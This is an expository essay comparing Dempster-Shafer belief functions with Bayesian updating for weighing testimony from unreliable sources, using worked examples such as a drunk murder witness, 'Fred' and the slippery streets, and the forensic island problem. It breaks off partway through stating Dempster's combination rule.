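# Belief functions and Bayesian updating for unreliable testimony

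## Reports from doubtful sources and the two ways of weighing them

Bayesian updating and the theory of belief functions are two methods for deciding how strongly to believe a claim based on a report from a source that may be wrong. The source might be a witness in court, a thermometer or a web page. A person can be mistaken, careless or lying, and an instrument can break. Both methods use a judgment of the source's reliability, meaning the probability that the person is reporting what they know or that the instrument is working. They differ in what other inputs they require and in how they treat the belief that the report does not justify.

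The Bayesian method uses the report to calculate the probability that the claim is true. The theory of belief functions, usually called Dempster-Shafer theory, assigns the claim only as much belief as the report supports and leaves the rest uncommitted.

A murder case from Denœux's (2010) tutorial *Theory of belief functions* can introduce both methods. The suspects are Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw the murderer walking away in the dark and can say only that it was a man. This witness is drunk 20% of the time. We assume that he can tell a man from a woman when sober, and that his report carries no information when he is drunk. The detective must decide how strongly to believe that the murderer was a man.

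### The Bayesian calculation

A probability function gives every proposition a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the proposition that covers all the possibilities. It is also additive, which means that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who learns B revises these numbers by conditioning. The new probability of A is the probability of A given B, which is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. This rules out every possibility that B excludes and scales up the rest until they again sum to 1.

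Conditioning on the witness's report requires a prior, which is the probability of the claim before the report, and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Neither follows from the 20% figure alone, so the detective has to add judgments. Suppose she begins with a probability of 1/3 for each suspect, which makes the prior for "a man" 2/3, and assumes that the witness, when drunk, says "a man" half the time, regardless of who did it.

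If the murderer was a man, the witness says so with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it was Mary, he says "a man" only when drunk, and then only half the time, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9. The prior odds on a man were 2 to 1, so the posterior odds are 18 to 1, a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95. Peter and John each rise from 0.33 to about 0.47, and Mary drops to about 0.05.

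The 0.95 depends on the added judgments as well as on the witness. If he says "a man" every time he is drunk, the likelihood ratio falls to 5 and the probability to 0.91. If we keep the original assumptions about his drinking but set the prior for a man at 1/2, the probability is 0.90. These changes are not large, but this is a mild case.

A Bayesian also has some freedom in deciding what to condition on. Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes designs in which one judges the probability of the answer directly from all the evidence from designs in which one holds some evidence back and conditions on it later. He thinks the choice of what to hold back is usually the most important one in a Bayesian analysis. He sees a practical problem with holding everything back, because the detective who sets aside all her evidence to condition on it later has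 nothing left to base her prior on and has more probabilities to judge than before. Some Bayesians reply that a rational person ought to have the required probabilities whether or not she can point to evidence for them, and much of the dispute between the two methods is over this claim.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The belief-function treatment begins with a frame of discernment, a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Here the frame is {Peter, John, Mary}. Any set of answers is a proposition. For instance, {Peter, John} is the proposition that the murderer was a man.

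Next comes mass. A mass function shares out a total of 1 among sets of answers, and the mass on a set belongs to that set as a whole, without favouring any smaller set inside it. In the murder case the two states of the witness settle the masses. With probability 0.8 he was sober, and then his report establishes that the murderer is in {Peter, John} and nothing finer. With probability 0.2 he was drunk, and his report establishes nothing. So

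m({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and m({Peter, John, Mary}) = 0.2.

A set with a mass above zero is a focal set, and this mass function has two. Denœux interprets the mass on a set as the probability of knowing only that the truth lies in that set, given the available evidence. Under this interpretation, the 0.2 on the whole frame is the probability of knowing nothing. It does not count as support for Mary, because the witness never accused her and could have been right by chance even if drunk.

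The belief in a proposition A, written Bel(A), is the sum of the masses of all non-empty sets contained in A. It measures how far the evidence supports A. The plausibility of A, written Pl(A), is the sum of the masses of all sets that overlap A. It measures how much of the evidence does not count against A. The two are related by Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

| Proposition | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
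|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| John | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter or John (a man) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| John or Mary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peter, John or Mary | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

"A man" has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. Mary has belief 0, since no evidence points to her, and plausibility 0.2, since she can be the culprit only if the witness was drunk. Peter has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and so does the proposition that he is innocent (John or Mary). From this evidence, the detective knows nothing about Peter individually, whereas the Bayesian calculation raised his probability from 0.33 to 0.47. That rise came from the even prior, which divided the suspicion of men equally between John and Peter.

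Denœux describes plausibility as an upper bound on the support that A could have once new information arrives, so a plausibility of 1 does not mean that A is very likely. The gap between belief and plausibility is the part of the evidence that supports neither A nor its negation. This gap is 0.2 for "a man" and 1 for Peter.

A mass function like this one, which puts some mass on a single set of answers and the rest on the whole frame, gives a simple support function. One witness's report usually produces a function of this kind. If the witness were drunk every night, all the mass would go to the frame. The result is the vacuous belief function, which represents total ignorance. Every proposition except the whole frame has belief 0, and every nonempty proposition has plausibility 1. The detective with her even prior would still assign probability 2/3 to the culprit being a man, because two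 of the three suspects are men.

Some people regard this ability to distinguish ignorance from known chances as the theory's main attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who knows little about wine. She is certain that a Schilcher is either red or white but has no idea which, so her belief is 0 for red, 0 for white and 1 for "red or white". For a coin she knows to be fair, her belief is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A Bayesian who split her opinion evenly over the wine would have the same numbers in both cases, and the difference would have to show up elsewhere, for instance in how readily she changed her mind.

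Probability functions are the special case of belief functions in which every focal set contains a single answer. A single-answer set that overlaps a proposition must lie inside it, so belief equals plausibility. If two propositions cannot both be true, each single-answer set counts toward the belief in at most one of them, so the belief that one or the other is true is the sum of the two beliefs. This additivity makes the belief function a probability function. The detective's Bayesian result is an example, with masses of 9/19 on Peter, 9/19 on John and 1/19 on Mary.

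Conversely, if the beliefs in the single answers add up to 1, the one-answer sets have all the mass, leaving none for larger sets. In the witness's case, those beliefs add up to 0, although the belief in "Peter or John" is 0.8. In general, belief functions guarantee only that, for incompatible A and B, the belief in "A or B" is at least the belief in A plus the belief in B.

In a technical sense, the language of belief functions generalises the Bayesian one. Shafer thinks it is more useful to contrast what the two kinds of argument assign probabilities to. A Bayesian argument needs a probability model for the answer to the question, here the identity of the murderer, whereas a belief-function argument needs one only for the evidence, here whether the witness was sober. The 0.8 initially describes the witness, and it becomes a degree of belief about the suspects only through the link between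 his being sober and his being right.

### From Hooper's witnesses to Dempster and Shafer

This kind of reasoning is older than Bayes's. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, traces its simplest form to George Hooper, an English clergyman and later Bishop of Bath and Wells, who developed it in the 1680s. His essay "A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony", published anonymously in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1699, distinguished reporters who pass a story along one after another from reporters who attest to it side by side. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, restates Hooper's rules for these two cases in modern terms. Neither rule uses a prior probability for the event. If A is reliable with probability p₁ and B with probability p₂, and B says that A said that something happened, the degree of belief that it happened is p₁p₂. If both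 testify to it independently, the degree of belief is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), because the event lacks support only if both witnesses are unreliable. For two witnesses who are each 80% reliable, the degree of belief is 0.64 in a chain and 0.96 side by side.

James Bernoulli went further in the fourth part of his *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), where he called probability a degree of certainty, differing from certainty as a part differs from the whole, and sorted arguments into pure and mixed. In his example, translated by Oscar Sheynin (Bernoulli, *On the Law of Large Numbers*), onlookers saw from a distance that the killer in a stabbing wore black, and Gracchus was one of four men in black in the brawl. The black tunic is a mixed argument because it proves Gracchus guilty in one case out of four and innocent in the other three. Later, Gracchus turns pale under questioning. His pallor is a pure argument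 because it proves him guilty if a bad conscience caused it, but proves nothing if something else did. In present-day terms, the tunic puts all its mass on single answers, 1/4 on guilt and 3/4 on innocence, while the pallor yields a simple support function. Bernoulli's rule for combining pure arguments is the same as Hooper's rule for witnesses who testify side by side.

When pure arguments pointed in opposite directions, Bernoulli weighed each side separately and compared the totals. A claim might then have 2/3 of certainty and its denial 3/4, making both probable, in the ratio of 8 to 9. These numbers are not additive, and they do not form a belief function either, because belief in a claim and belief in its denial cannot sum to more than 1.

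Bernoulli warned that careless use of his rules led to "shameful mistakes", and one of his examples concerns trust in a source. A notary has signed a document, and since hardly one notary in fifty would dare to commit a fraud, the document seems to have 49/50 of certainty in its favour. But this notary has a terrible reputation and stood to gain, and the document records a loan of 10,000 gold coins by a man whose whole property came to about 100. That evidence puts forgery at 999/1000. Bernoulli refuses to weigh the two fractions against each other. Anyone who thinks this notary dishonest already takes him to be the one in fifty, so the honesty of the other forty-nine no longer supports the document. The Swiss mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert corrected Bernoulli's rules later in the century and published his thoughts on subjective probability in his *Neues Organon* of 1764. Bayes's work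 was in print by then, and the additive theory that Laplace later built up displaced this older approach.

It came back through statistics. R. A. Fisher had argued that data could sometimes yield probabilities for an unknown quantity without any prior, but most statisticians were unconvinced. Dempster, at Harvard, spent part of the 1960s trying to work out how much of the idea could be saved. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) supplied the mathematics. A multivalued mapping sends each point of one space to a set of points in another, rather than to a single point as an ordinary mapping does. Probabilities on the first space then determine a lower and an upper probability for each proposition about the second. In the murder case the first space is {sober, drunk}, and the mapping sends "sober" to {Peter, John} and "drunk" to the whole frame. The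 lower and upper probabilities are the belief and plausibility columns of the table. The paper also contained a rule for combining sources, now known as Dempster's rule.

Shafer began an intensive study of Dempster's articles in the summer of 1971, as a doctoral student. He says in his 2016 memoir that he found the probability calculus convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief, and that he wondered why Dempster's calculus should not be used for everyday, non-statistical evidence. His dissertation renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief". *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, published in 1976, began as a paper about a conjecture that few readers later noticed. The introductory chapters caught on, with their plain vocabulary for partial belief and their representation of ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question. Engineers and AI researchers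 could follow the mathematics and saw work to do because, as Shafer writes, "My rules seemed newly made up; others could make up some more."

### Several theories under one name

Jeff Barnett introduced the name "Dempster-Shafer" in 1981, and it now covers theories that share the definitions above but differ in what the numbers mean. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets counts at least five, including his own transferable belief model, which takes masses as basic and assumes no underlying probability. He blames the shared name for most of the confusion and error in the literature.

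The founders' own views are hard to classify. According to lecture slides from NC State (2022), Dempster interprets a belief function roughly as a set of bounds on probabilities, while Shafer treats it as something in its own right, whatever the probabilities may be. Yet in their joint foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), they write that the theory is best regarded as a way of using probability, and they regret attempts, including Smets's, to separate the two. These positions are easier to reconcile if one asks which question the probabilities are about. Shafer uses probability for the evidence but does not assume that there is a true but unknown probability that Peter did it.

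Shafer makes that concrete with coded messages. Someone draws a code at random, with known chances, and uses it to send a message. The recipient sees the message but not which code was drawn. Under one code it means "a man", and under another it means nothing. The chance of each code becomes the mass on what the message would mean under that code. A person who says her evidence gives belief 0.8 to "a man" is comparing the strength of that evidence to such a setup. One can also read the 0.8 as the lowest of many possible probabilities for "a man". Peter Williams and later Peter Walley built a theory on that reading, but Shafer regards it as a different theory with different standard examples.

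For the single report in the murder case, the choice makes no difference because every version produces the same table. It matters once the detective learns more, for example that the murderer was blond. On Dempster's approach, she moves each mass to whatever part of its set the new fact leaves possible. If the table instead holds bounds on unknown probabilities, she should apply Bayes' rule to every probability function within those bounds and report the lowest and highest results. The two procedures can give very different answers from the same table.

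## What one report supports

The two methods can disagree over a single report, before anyone learns a further fact. Shafer illustrates this with a man called Fred, who announces that the streets outside are slippery. The listener knows from experience that about 80% of Fred's announcements are truthful reports of what he knows. In the other 20%, Fred carelessly says whatever comes into his mind, whether or not it is true.

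### Fred and the slippery streets

The frame has two answers, "slippery" and "not slippery". The same reasoning as for the drunk witness gives a mass of 0.8 to "slippery" and 0.2 to the whole frame. "Slippery" therefore has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, and "not slippery" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

A Bayesian who wants to use the 80% figure needs two more numbers. One is p, the prior probability that the streets are slippery, judged from everything except Fred's announcement. The other is q, the chance that a careless remark of Fred's happens to be accurate. Fred could have come to say "slippery" in three ways:

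- He is truthful and the streets are slippery, with probability 0.8p.
- He is careless, the streets are slippery and his remark happens to be accurate, with probability 0.2pq.
- He is careless, the streets are not slippery and his remark is wrong, with probability 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q).

The streets are slippery in the first two cases, so

P(slippery | announcement) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q)).

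When p and q are both 0.5, the answer is 0.9. If we keep p at 0.5 and vary q, the denominator stays at 0.5 and the formula reduces to 0.8 + 0.2q. As q rises from 0 to 1, the answer rises from 0.8, the belief, to 1, the plausibility.

A Bayesian's probability can fall below 0.8 if the prior is not even. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.5, for example, it is 0.5. Since 0.8 is not the lowest probability she could reach, belief functions do more than save her from choosing p and q.

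Suppose Fred reports on the streets on 1,000 mornings, and the streets are slippery on 100 of them. On the slippery mornings he is truthful 80 times and careless 20 times, and half of his careless reports are accurate, so he says "slippery" 90 times. On the other 900 mornings he is careless 180 times and wrong in half of those cases, so he says "slippery" another 90 times. Half of his warnings are therefore false, although he is truthful on 80% of all mornings.

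The table gives the Bayesian answer for several values of p and q. The belief is 0.8 in every cell.

| Prior p | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, remarks that people often read beliefs as lower bounds on probabilities and that this reading is easily shown to be wrong. A Bayesian with a low prior ends up with a probability below 0.8 for "slippery", outside the set of probability functions for which 0.8 is the lower bound. The 0.8 measures how far Fred's announcement alone supports the claim. A listener with other evidence, such as a warm and dry morning, should not treat it as her overall confidence. In a belief-function analysis, she would represent the weather by a second belief function and use Dempster's rule to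 combine it with the one for Fred's announcement.

### Does the listener need the missing numbers?

Shafer accepts that the Bayesian argument is clearly more convincing than the belief function when the listener has good evidence for p and q, since the formula then takes more into account. He objects to it when her evidence for those two numbers is much poorer than her evidence for the 80%.

Shafer thinks that q may be a weaker point here than the prior, which critics of Bayesian methods usually attack. Most people have some idea whether the streets are likely to be slippery, but they may have no idea how often Fred's careless remarks turn out to be true.

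Shafer also anticipates the objection that the formula gives the correct probability even if nobody can say what it is, and that this probability almost certainly differs from 0.8. He calls this criticism "fundamentally misguided". He argues that we can speak of a correct probability only if we can convincingly compare the situation to a game of chance. The listener cannot make that comparison for careless Fred's behaviour, which is a different problem from not yet knowing the odds.

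The two sides stated their disagreement more generally in a 1987 issue of *Statistical Science*. Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, wrote that most applications lack some of the inputs a Bayesian analysis requires. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, replied with the challenge that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better.

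According to Laskey, a Bayesian who has no firm value for p or q can still assume values, or work out how the answer depends on them, as in the table above. The second option seems to me to meet much of Shafer's worry. If the listener knows nothing about q but puts p at 0.1, she can report that the probability lies between 0.31 and 1. The width of that range reflects her ignorance of q. Unlike the belief of 0.8, the range also shows that her answer could be well below 0.8 if Fred's careless remarks are usually wrong.

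Laskey's further objection does not depend on knowing the missing numbers. It uses one of Shafer's standard examples, the randomly chosen code. A spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She learns that it will, learns that it will not, or cannot tell. She then sends a codeword, using the first code with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Laskey compares two versions of this example that differ only in the first code.

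| What the spy found | First code, version 1 | First code, version 2 | Second code, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | APPLE | APPLE | APPLE |
| No attack | CHERRY | BANANA | BANANA |
| Could not tell | BANANA | BANANA | CHERRY |

The message is BANANA. In both versions, it means "no attack" under the second code and is compatible with either answer under the first. The belief in "no attack" is therefore 2/3, and the other 1/3 is uncommitted.

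A Bayesian treats the two versions differently. Let the prior odds that the spy found "no attack" rather than "could not tell" be a to 1. In version 1, a spy who found "no attack" sends BANANA with probability 2/3, and one who could not tell sends it with probability 1/3, so the odds become 2a to 1. In version 2, a spy who found "no attack" is certain to send BANANA, so the odds become 3a to 1. If a is 1, the probability that she found "no attack" is 2/3 in version 1 and 3/4 in version 2.

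BANANA is stronger evidence for "no attack" in version 2 whatever the value of a, as long as both findings are possible. I therefore find the example more damaging than the dispute over Fred. Shafer can say that nobody has evidence for a, but the comparison holds without such evidence.

A defender of belief functions can answer that the first code proves nothing about the enemy's plans in either version, and that belief should measure only what the evidence proves. Laskey also considers the reply that Shafer's own examples, unlike version 2, give each codeword only one meaning under each code. She doubts that this helps, because it is hard to see why a double meaning should make the method inapplicable. She thinks anyone who accepts equal beliefs in the two versions should also accept Dempster's rule, which follows from the same way of assigning belief. Anyone who wants more belief in version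 2 disagrees with the theory's starting point.

### What a report reveals about its source

Fred says "slippery" on 180 of the 1,000 mornings, and he is being truthful on only 80 of those. His reliability is 80% before he speaks, but 44% once he has said something that was unlikely to be true. The belief-function calculation keeps the original 80%. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about whether the listener should revise the source's reliability after hearing the report.

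An example from Smets shows how easy it is to miss the revision. A witness to a murder, whose reliability is 0.7, testifies that the killer is male. Before the testimony, a male and a female killer seem equally likely. Smets gives the Bayesian answer as an average. If the witness is reliable, the killer is certainly male, and if not, the probability stays at 0.5:

1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

His own transferable belief model gives a belief of 0.7. He calls the 0.7 the justified component of the probability and the remaining 0.15 the random component. In his view, the random component would matter only if the killer had been picked at random from a population that was half male. He adds that a court may not convict a suspect on the grounds that members of some group commit most crimes, so figures about the population of killers have no bearing on the case.

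Now suppose that other evidence makes a male killer unlikely, with a prior of 0.1, and that an unreliable witness says "male" or "female" at random, with equal chances. The same averaging formula would give 1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.73. Bayes' rule gives a much lower number. If the killer is male, the witness says so with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If she is female, he says "male" with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability that the killer is male is then

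(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.085 / 0.22 = 0.386.

The testimony also changes the probability that the witness is reliable. A reliable witness says "male" only if the killer is male, so the joint probability that he is reliable and says "male" is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Dividing by 0.22, the total probability that he says "male", gives a revised reliability of 0.318. Using 0.318 instead of 0.7 in the averaging formula gives 1 × 0.318 + 0.1 × 0.682 = 0.386, which agrees with Bayes' rule. The formula is correct when it uses the reliability after the testimony, but Smets used the reliability before it. His example still gave the right answer because the two are equal when the prior is 0.5.

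| Prior for "male" | Reliability after the report | Bayesian probability | Average with reliability fixed at 0.7 | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.386 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.808 | 0.981 | 0.97 | 0.7 |

Trust in a source rises if the claim's prior probability is higher than the chance that an unreliable source would have made the same claim, and falls if the prior is lower. An improbable claim therefore does not always reduce trust in its source. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, the witness names one of them, and an unreliable witness would pick a name at random. The prior that the named suspect is guilty and the chance that an unreliable witness would name him are both 0.01, so the witness's reliability stays at 0.7. The probability of guilt is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703. A correct random guess adds only 0.003, so the Bayesian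 answer nearly matches the belief of 0.7. The two methods agree closely when a careless source has many equally likely ways to be wrong.

In a belief-function analysis, a single report does not change the 0.7 probability that the witness is reliable, because the report is possible whether or not he is reliable. If he is reliable, the killer is male, and if he is not, the killer could be anyone. The probability changes only when other evidence contradicts him. A listener who finds the testimony hard to believe has to enter her reasons as separate evidence, or her doubts will not affect her trust in him.

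Cohen (2013) criticises this feature, although he used belief functions himself when he designed an expert system for interpreting aerial photographs. He observes that Shafer's approach requires one to judge a source's reliability as if one did not know what it had reported. But people ordinarily reconsider a source after hearing what it says, or after another source contradicts or confirms it.

Cohen was not satisfied with the Bayesian alternatives of the time either. He thought that models that revise an expert's credibility in light of the testimony became extremely complex even in simple cases. They also needed priors throughout, which made it hard to weigh independent arguments separately. He kept belief functions and added a second process, which treats reliability judgments as assumptions and reopens them when lines of evidence conflict. He measures conflict by the belief on both sides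 of a question, so a single report produces none, however absurd. His system would still need the listener's background knowledge as a separate input.

### Bayesian models of trust

The Bayesian calculation for a single report is fairly simple. The witness example needed only a prior, a reliability and the chance that an unreliable witness says "male". It follows a model that the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann use in *Testimony* (2003) to study why an odd story from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a plausible one. In their model, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random.

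*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. Olsson's listener has a probability distribution over the chance x that the source is right, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), rather than sorting sources into two kinds. After a report, she gives more weight to the values of x that made the report likely. Both models assume that, before the report, the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true.

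Suppose the listener begins with the density 2x, which favours reliable sources and has a mean of 2/3. When she hears a claim to which she gave a prior of 0.1, her probability for it rises to 0.18 and the mean of x falls to 0.55. If the source then makes a second, unrelated claim with the same prior, the mean falls to 0.45. She now expects the source to be wrong more often than right, so its next report will lower her probability for whatever it asserts. This cannot happen in the Bovens and Hartmann model, where a source is at worst uninformative.

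After a source's first report, the listener's opinion of the source and her opinion of the claim are no longer independent, which matters if the source speaks again about the same question. In the witness example with a prior of 0.1, the killer is certainly male if the witness is reliable, and probably female if he is not. Suppose that he says "male" a second time, and that an unreliable witness guesses afresh each time. Calculating from the original probabilities gives 0.53 for a male killer and raises the witness's reliability from 0.32 to 0.48, because a guesser might well have changed his answer. If the listener instead treats the revised probabilities, 0.386 and 0.318, as independent, she gets 0.55 for a male killer, but the reliability falls again, to 0.27.

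Merdes and colleagues regard the full calculation as correct, but they object that it does not really use what the listener learns about the source. The final belief in the claim depends only on her original trust, and the revised trust is a by-product. That objection seems too strong to me, because the listener needs the revised trust if the source next speaks about an unrelated matter.

They have a more practical reason to doubt the value of these models. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to study the effects of misjudging the quality of evidence and which strategies help. Merdes and colleagues extended this work to the Bovens and Hartmann model. A simulated listener received ten reports on one claim from a single source and never learned whether any of them was true. The researchers varied the source's accuracy from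 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of accuracy and base rate (how often claims of that kind are true).

Listeners who started with a prior of 0.5 and revised their trust after each report were hardly more accurate than listeners who kept their trust fixed at about 0.66. Neither group was accurate when the source was usually wrong. They began with mild trust, so they took the source's consistent errors as true. When the listeners used the true base rate as their prior, the Olsson model did better with such sources. But when the base rate was extreme and the source was reliable, it did worse than fixed trust, because the listeners' expectations almost completely outweighed the reports.

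These results do not undermine the calculation for the murder witness, because its prior of 0.1 came from other evidence. But they suggest that a listener without such evidence gains little by judging a source against her own expectations. In both models, if her prior is 0.5, the first report leaves her trust in the source unchanged unless she thinks an unreliable source favours one answer. She can estimate reliability much better if she can check past reports against what happened, as people can with pregnancy tests.

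### How people revise their trust

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people change their trust in a source because of what it says. Participants read short claims on several topics, some expected and some surprising, from sources that seemed more or less reliable. For example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either valium or plenty to drink for a severe cough. Participants rated the claims or the sources from 0 to 10 before and after reading who had said what.

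In the first pair of experiments, with 99 and 131 participants, an expected claim raised the source's reliability rating by about 0.45 points and a surprising one lowered it by about 1.1. A replication with new participants confirmed the rise, at about 0.5 points. The drop was only 0.2 points, and the data were too uncertain to show whether surprising claims had any effect.

A third experiment avoided the word "reliable". Its 416 participants rated a neutral claim, some after reading an expected or surprising claim from the same source. The neutral claim scored about 0.6 points higher after an expected claim than after a surprising one. This is perhaps the best evidence that people revise their trust spontaneously, since nobody had asked them to think about the source.

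Unreliable sources also made people believe claims less than they had before, by about 0.7 points in the first experiment and 1.7 in the replication. That fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which an unreliable source should have no effect. I would be careful about generalising from this, because participants had a specific reason to suspect some of the sources, such as a drug addict who may have had a motive for recommending valium.

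### Ignorance, disbelief and the island problem

The Bayesian revision of trust depends on a prior for the claim, so it matters what a listener should do when she has no idea whether the claim is true. Smets argues that no probability function can represent this state. In his example, three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them. Exactly one of the propositions is true, but you do not know what any of them is. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B", and so should believe these two equally as well.

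A probability function cannot satisfy both requirements, because symmetry gives 1/3 to C and 2/3 to "A or B". Among belief functions, only the vacuous one can, because the belief in "A or B" is at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B.

A Bayesian will reject the second requirement. If holding the true paper won a prize, nearly everyone would rather hold two papers than one. Smets can grant this, because he separates the strength of a belief from the probability used in betting. But then the argument will persuade only people who already accept that separation.

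Kerkvliet and Meester (2015) defend the vacuous belief function on legal grounds in *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*. They distinguish lack of belief, which comes from having no evidence for a proposition, from disbelief, which comes from having evidence against it. Suppose a suspect's only alibi comes from a witness with reliability 0.8, and the court dismisses the testimony. Belief in innocence falls from 0.8 to 0, and belief in guilt stays at 0. If the court used probabilities, and the alibi had raised the probability of innocence from 0.5 to 0.9, dismissing it would raise the probability of guilt from 0.1 back to 0.5. A Bayesian can say that this only restores the prior. Kerkvliet and Meester would answer that the prior of 0.5 was already a claim about the suspect that no evidence supported.

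In a Dutch case they mention, a car with two people in it caused an accident, and nobody could establish who had been driving. The usual Bayesian solution gives each person a probability of 1/2 of having driven. In their view, the court knows only that one of the two drove, so the belief should be 1 for the pair and 0 for each person. They point out that a court tries individuals, not groups.

The island problem, a standard puzzle in forensic statistics, illustrates this numerically. Someone on an island of 101 people has committed a crime and left behind a DNA profile that 1% of people have. Investigators test a randomly chosen inhabitant and find that she has the profile.

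A Bayesian who initially suspects everyone equally gives her a prior of 1/101, or odds of 1 to 100. She is certain to match if she is the culprit and has a 1% chance of matching if she is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, which raises the odds to 1 to 1 and the probability of guilt to 0.5. With N other inhabitants and a profile frequency of p, the probability of guilt is 1 / (1 + Np).

Kerkvliet and Meester assign ordinary probabilities to who has the profile but not to who committed the crime. Before the test, the belief that some islander did it is 1, but the belief that any particular islander did it is 0. After the match, the culprit must be among the people with the profile, who include the woman. If three others have it, the mass for that possibility goes to a set of four suspects. It goes to her alone only if nobody else has the profile. The belief in her guilt is therefore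 the probability that all 100 others lack it, which is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For N others and a profile frequency of p, it is (1 − p)ᴺ. The belief in her innocence is 0 because every focal set includes her, so the remaining 0.63 is uncommitted.

They show that the belief in guilt their method gives is always lower than the Bayesian probability based on an even prior, and that adding that prior to their method gives the Bayesian answer. They reject Dempster's rule for combining sources and need only Dempster conditioning, which shifts masses in the same way as in the case of the blond murderer.

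The two analyses also disagree about the other islanders, so the lower number does not simply reflect greater caution in the belief-function analysis. The Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 0.18 that nobody else has the profile, half the belief-function figure. It assumes that the culprit was equally likely to be anyone. On that assumption, a culprit with the profile is more probable on an island where many people have it, so the crime scene is evidence that the profile is common there. Kerkvliet and Meester assign no probabilities to who the culprit is, so they do not draw this conclusion. Laskey's objection to the two spy stories also applies here.

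Some critics say that a theory that allows zero belief in both guilt and innocence is useless to a court, which has to reach a verdict. Kerkvliet and Meester reply that this objection confuses belief with decision. A judge should convict only if the belief in guilt is high enough, so a judge with zero belief in both will acquit.

They acknowledge that their method does not settle which population to consider, so an investigator who claims complete ignorance about the individuals still has to decide how many are suspects. The choice can matter a great deal. If the island has 1,001 inhabitants, the Bayesian probability of guilt drops from 0.5 to 0.09, while the belief drops from 0.37 to about 0.00004.

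## Combining several reports

From Fred's announcement alone, the listener has a 0.8 degree of belief that the streets are slippery. Shafer then adds a thermometer to the example. It shows 31 degrees Fahrenheit, and the listener knows that traffic keeps ice from forming on these streets at that temperature. So if the thermometer is working, which she thinks is 99% likely, the streets are not slippery. She also judges that whether Fred is being careless is independent of whether the thermometer is working, since he has not been close enough to see it this morning.

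### Fred against the thermometer

Fred may be truthful or careless, and the thermometer may be working or broken. The listener judges Fred's reliability to be independent of the thermometer's, so she finds the chance of each combination by multiplying the chances of its two parts.

| Fred | Thermometer | Chance at first | Chance after rescaling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Working | 0.792 | 0 | Impossible |
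| Truthful | Broken | 0.008 | 0.04 | Slippery |
| Careless | Working | 0.198 | 0.95 | Not slippery |
| Careless | Broken | 0.002 | 0.01 | Nothing |

Fred and the thermometer contradict each other, so they cannot both be right, and the listener strikes out the first case. The probabilities of the other three add up to 0.208, and dividing each by 0.208 makes them sum to 1 again. Her belief in "slippery" is now 0.04 and her belief in "not slippery" is 0.95. The remaining 0.01 is uncommitted, which makes the plausibility of "slippery" 0.05.

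The contradiction reduces the listener's trust in Fred far more than her trust in the thermometer. The chance that he is being truthful falls from 0.8 to 0.04, while the chance that the thermometer is working falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. On the belief-function analysis, she had no reason to revise her trust in Fred from his report alone, but she does once a second source disagrees with him.

A Bayesian gets nearly the same result if she starts with an even prior and assumes that careless people and broken thermometers are right half the time. Fred's report then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of "slippery", and the thermometer reading has one of 199 against it. The combined odds of "slippery" are 9 to 199, a probability of 0.043, which lies between the belief and the plausibility.

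### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule extends this calculation to any two belief functions on the same frame, provided that they come from independent evidence. For every non-empty set A,

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C)] / (1 − K),

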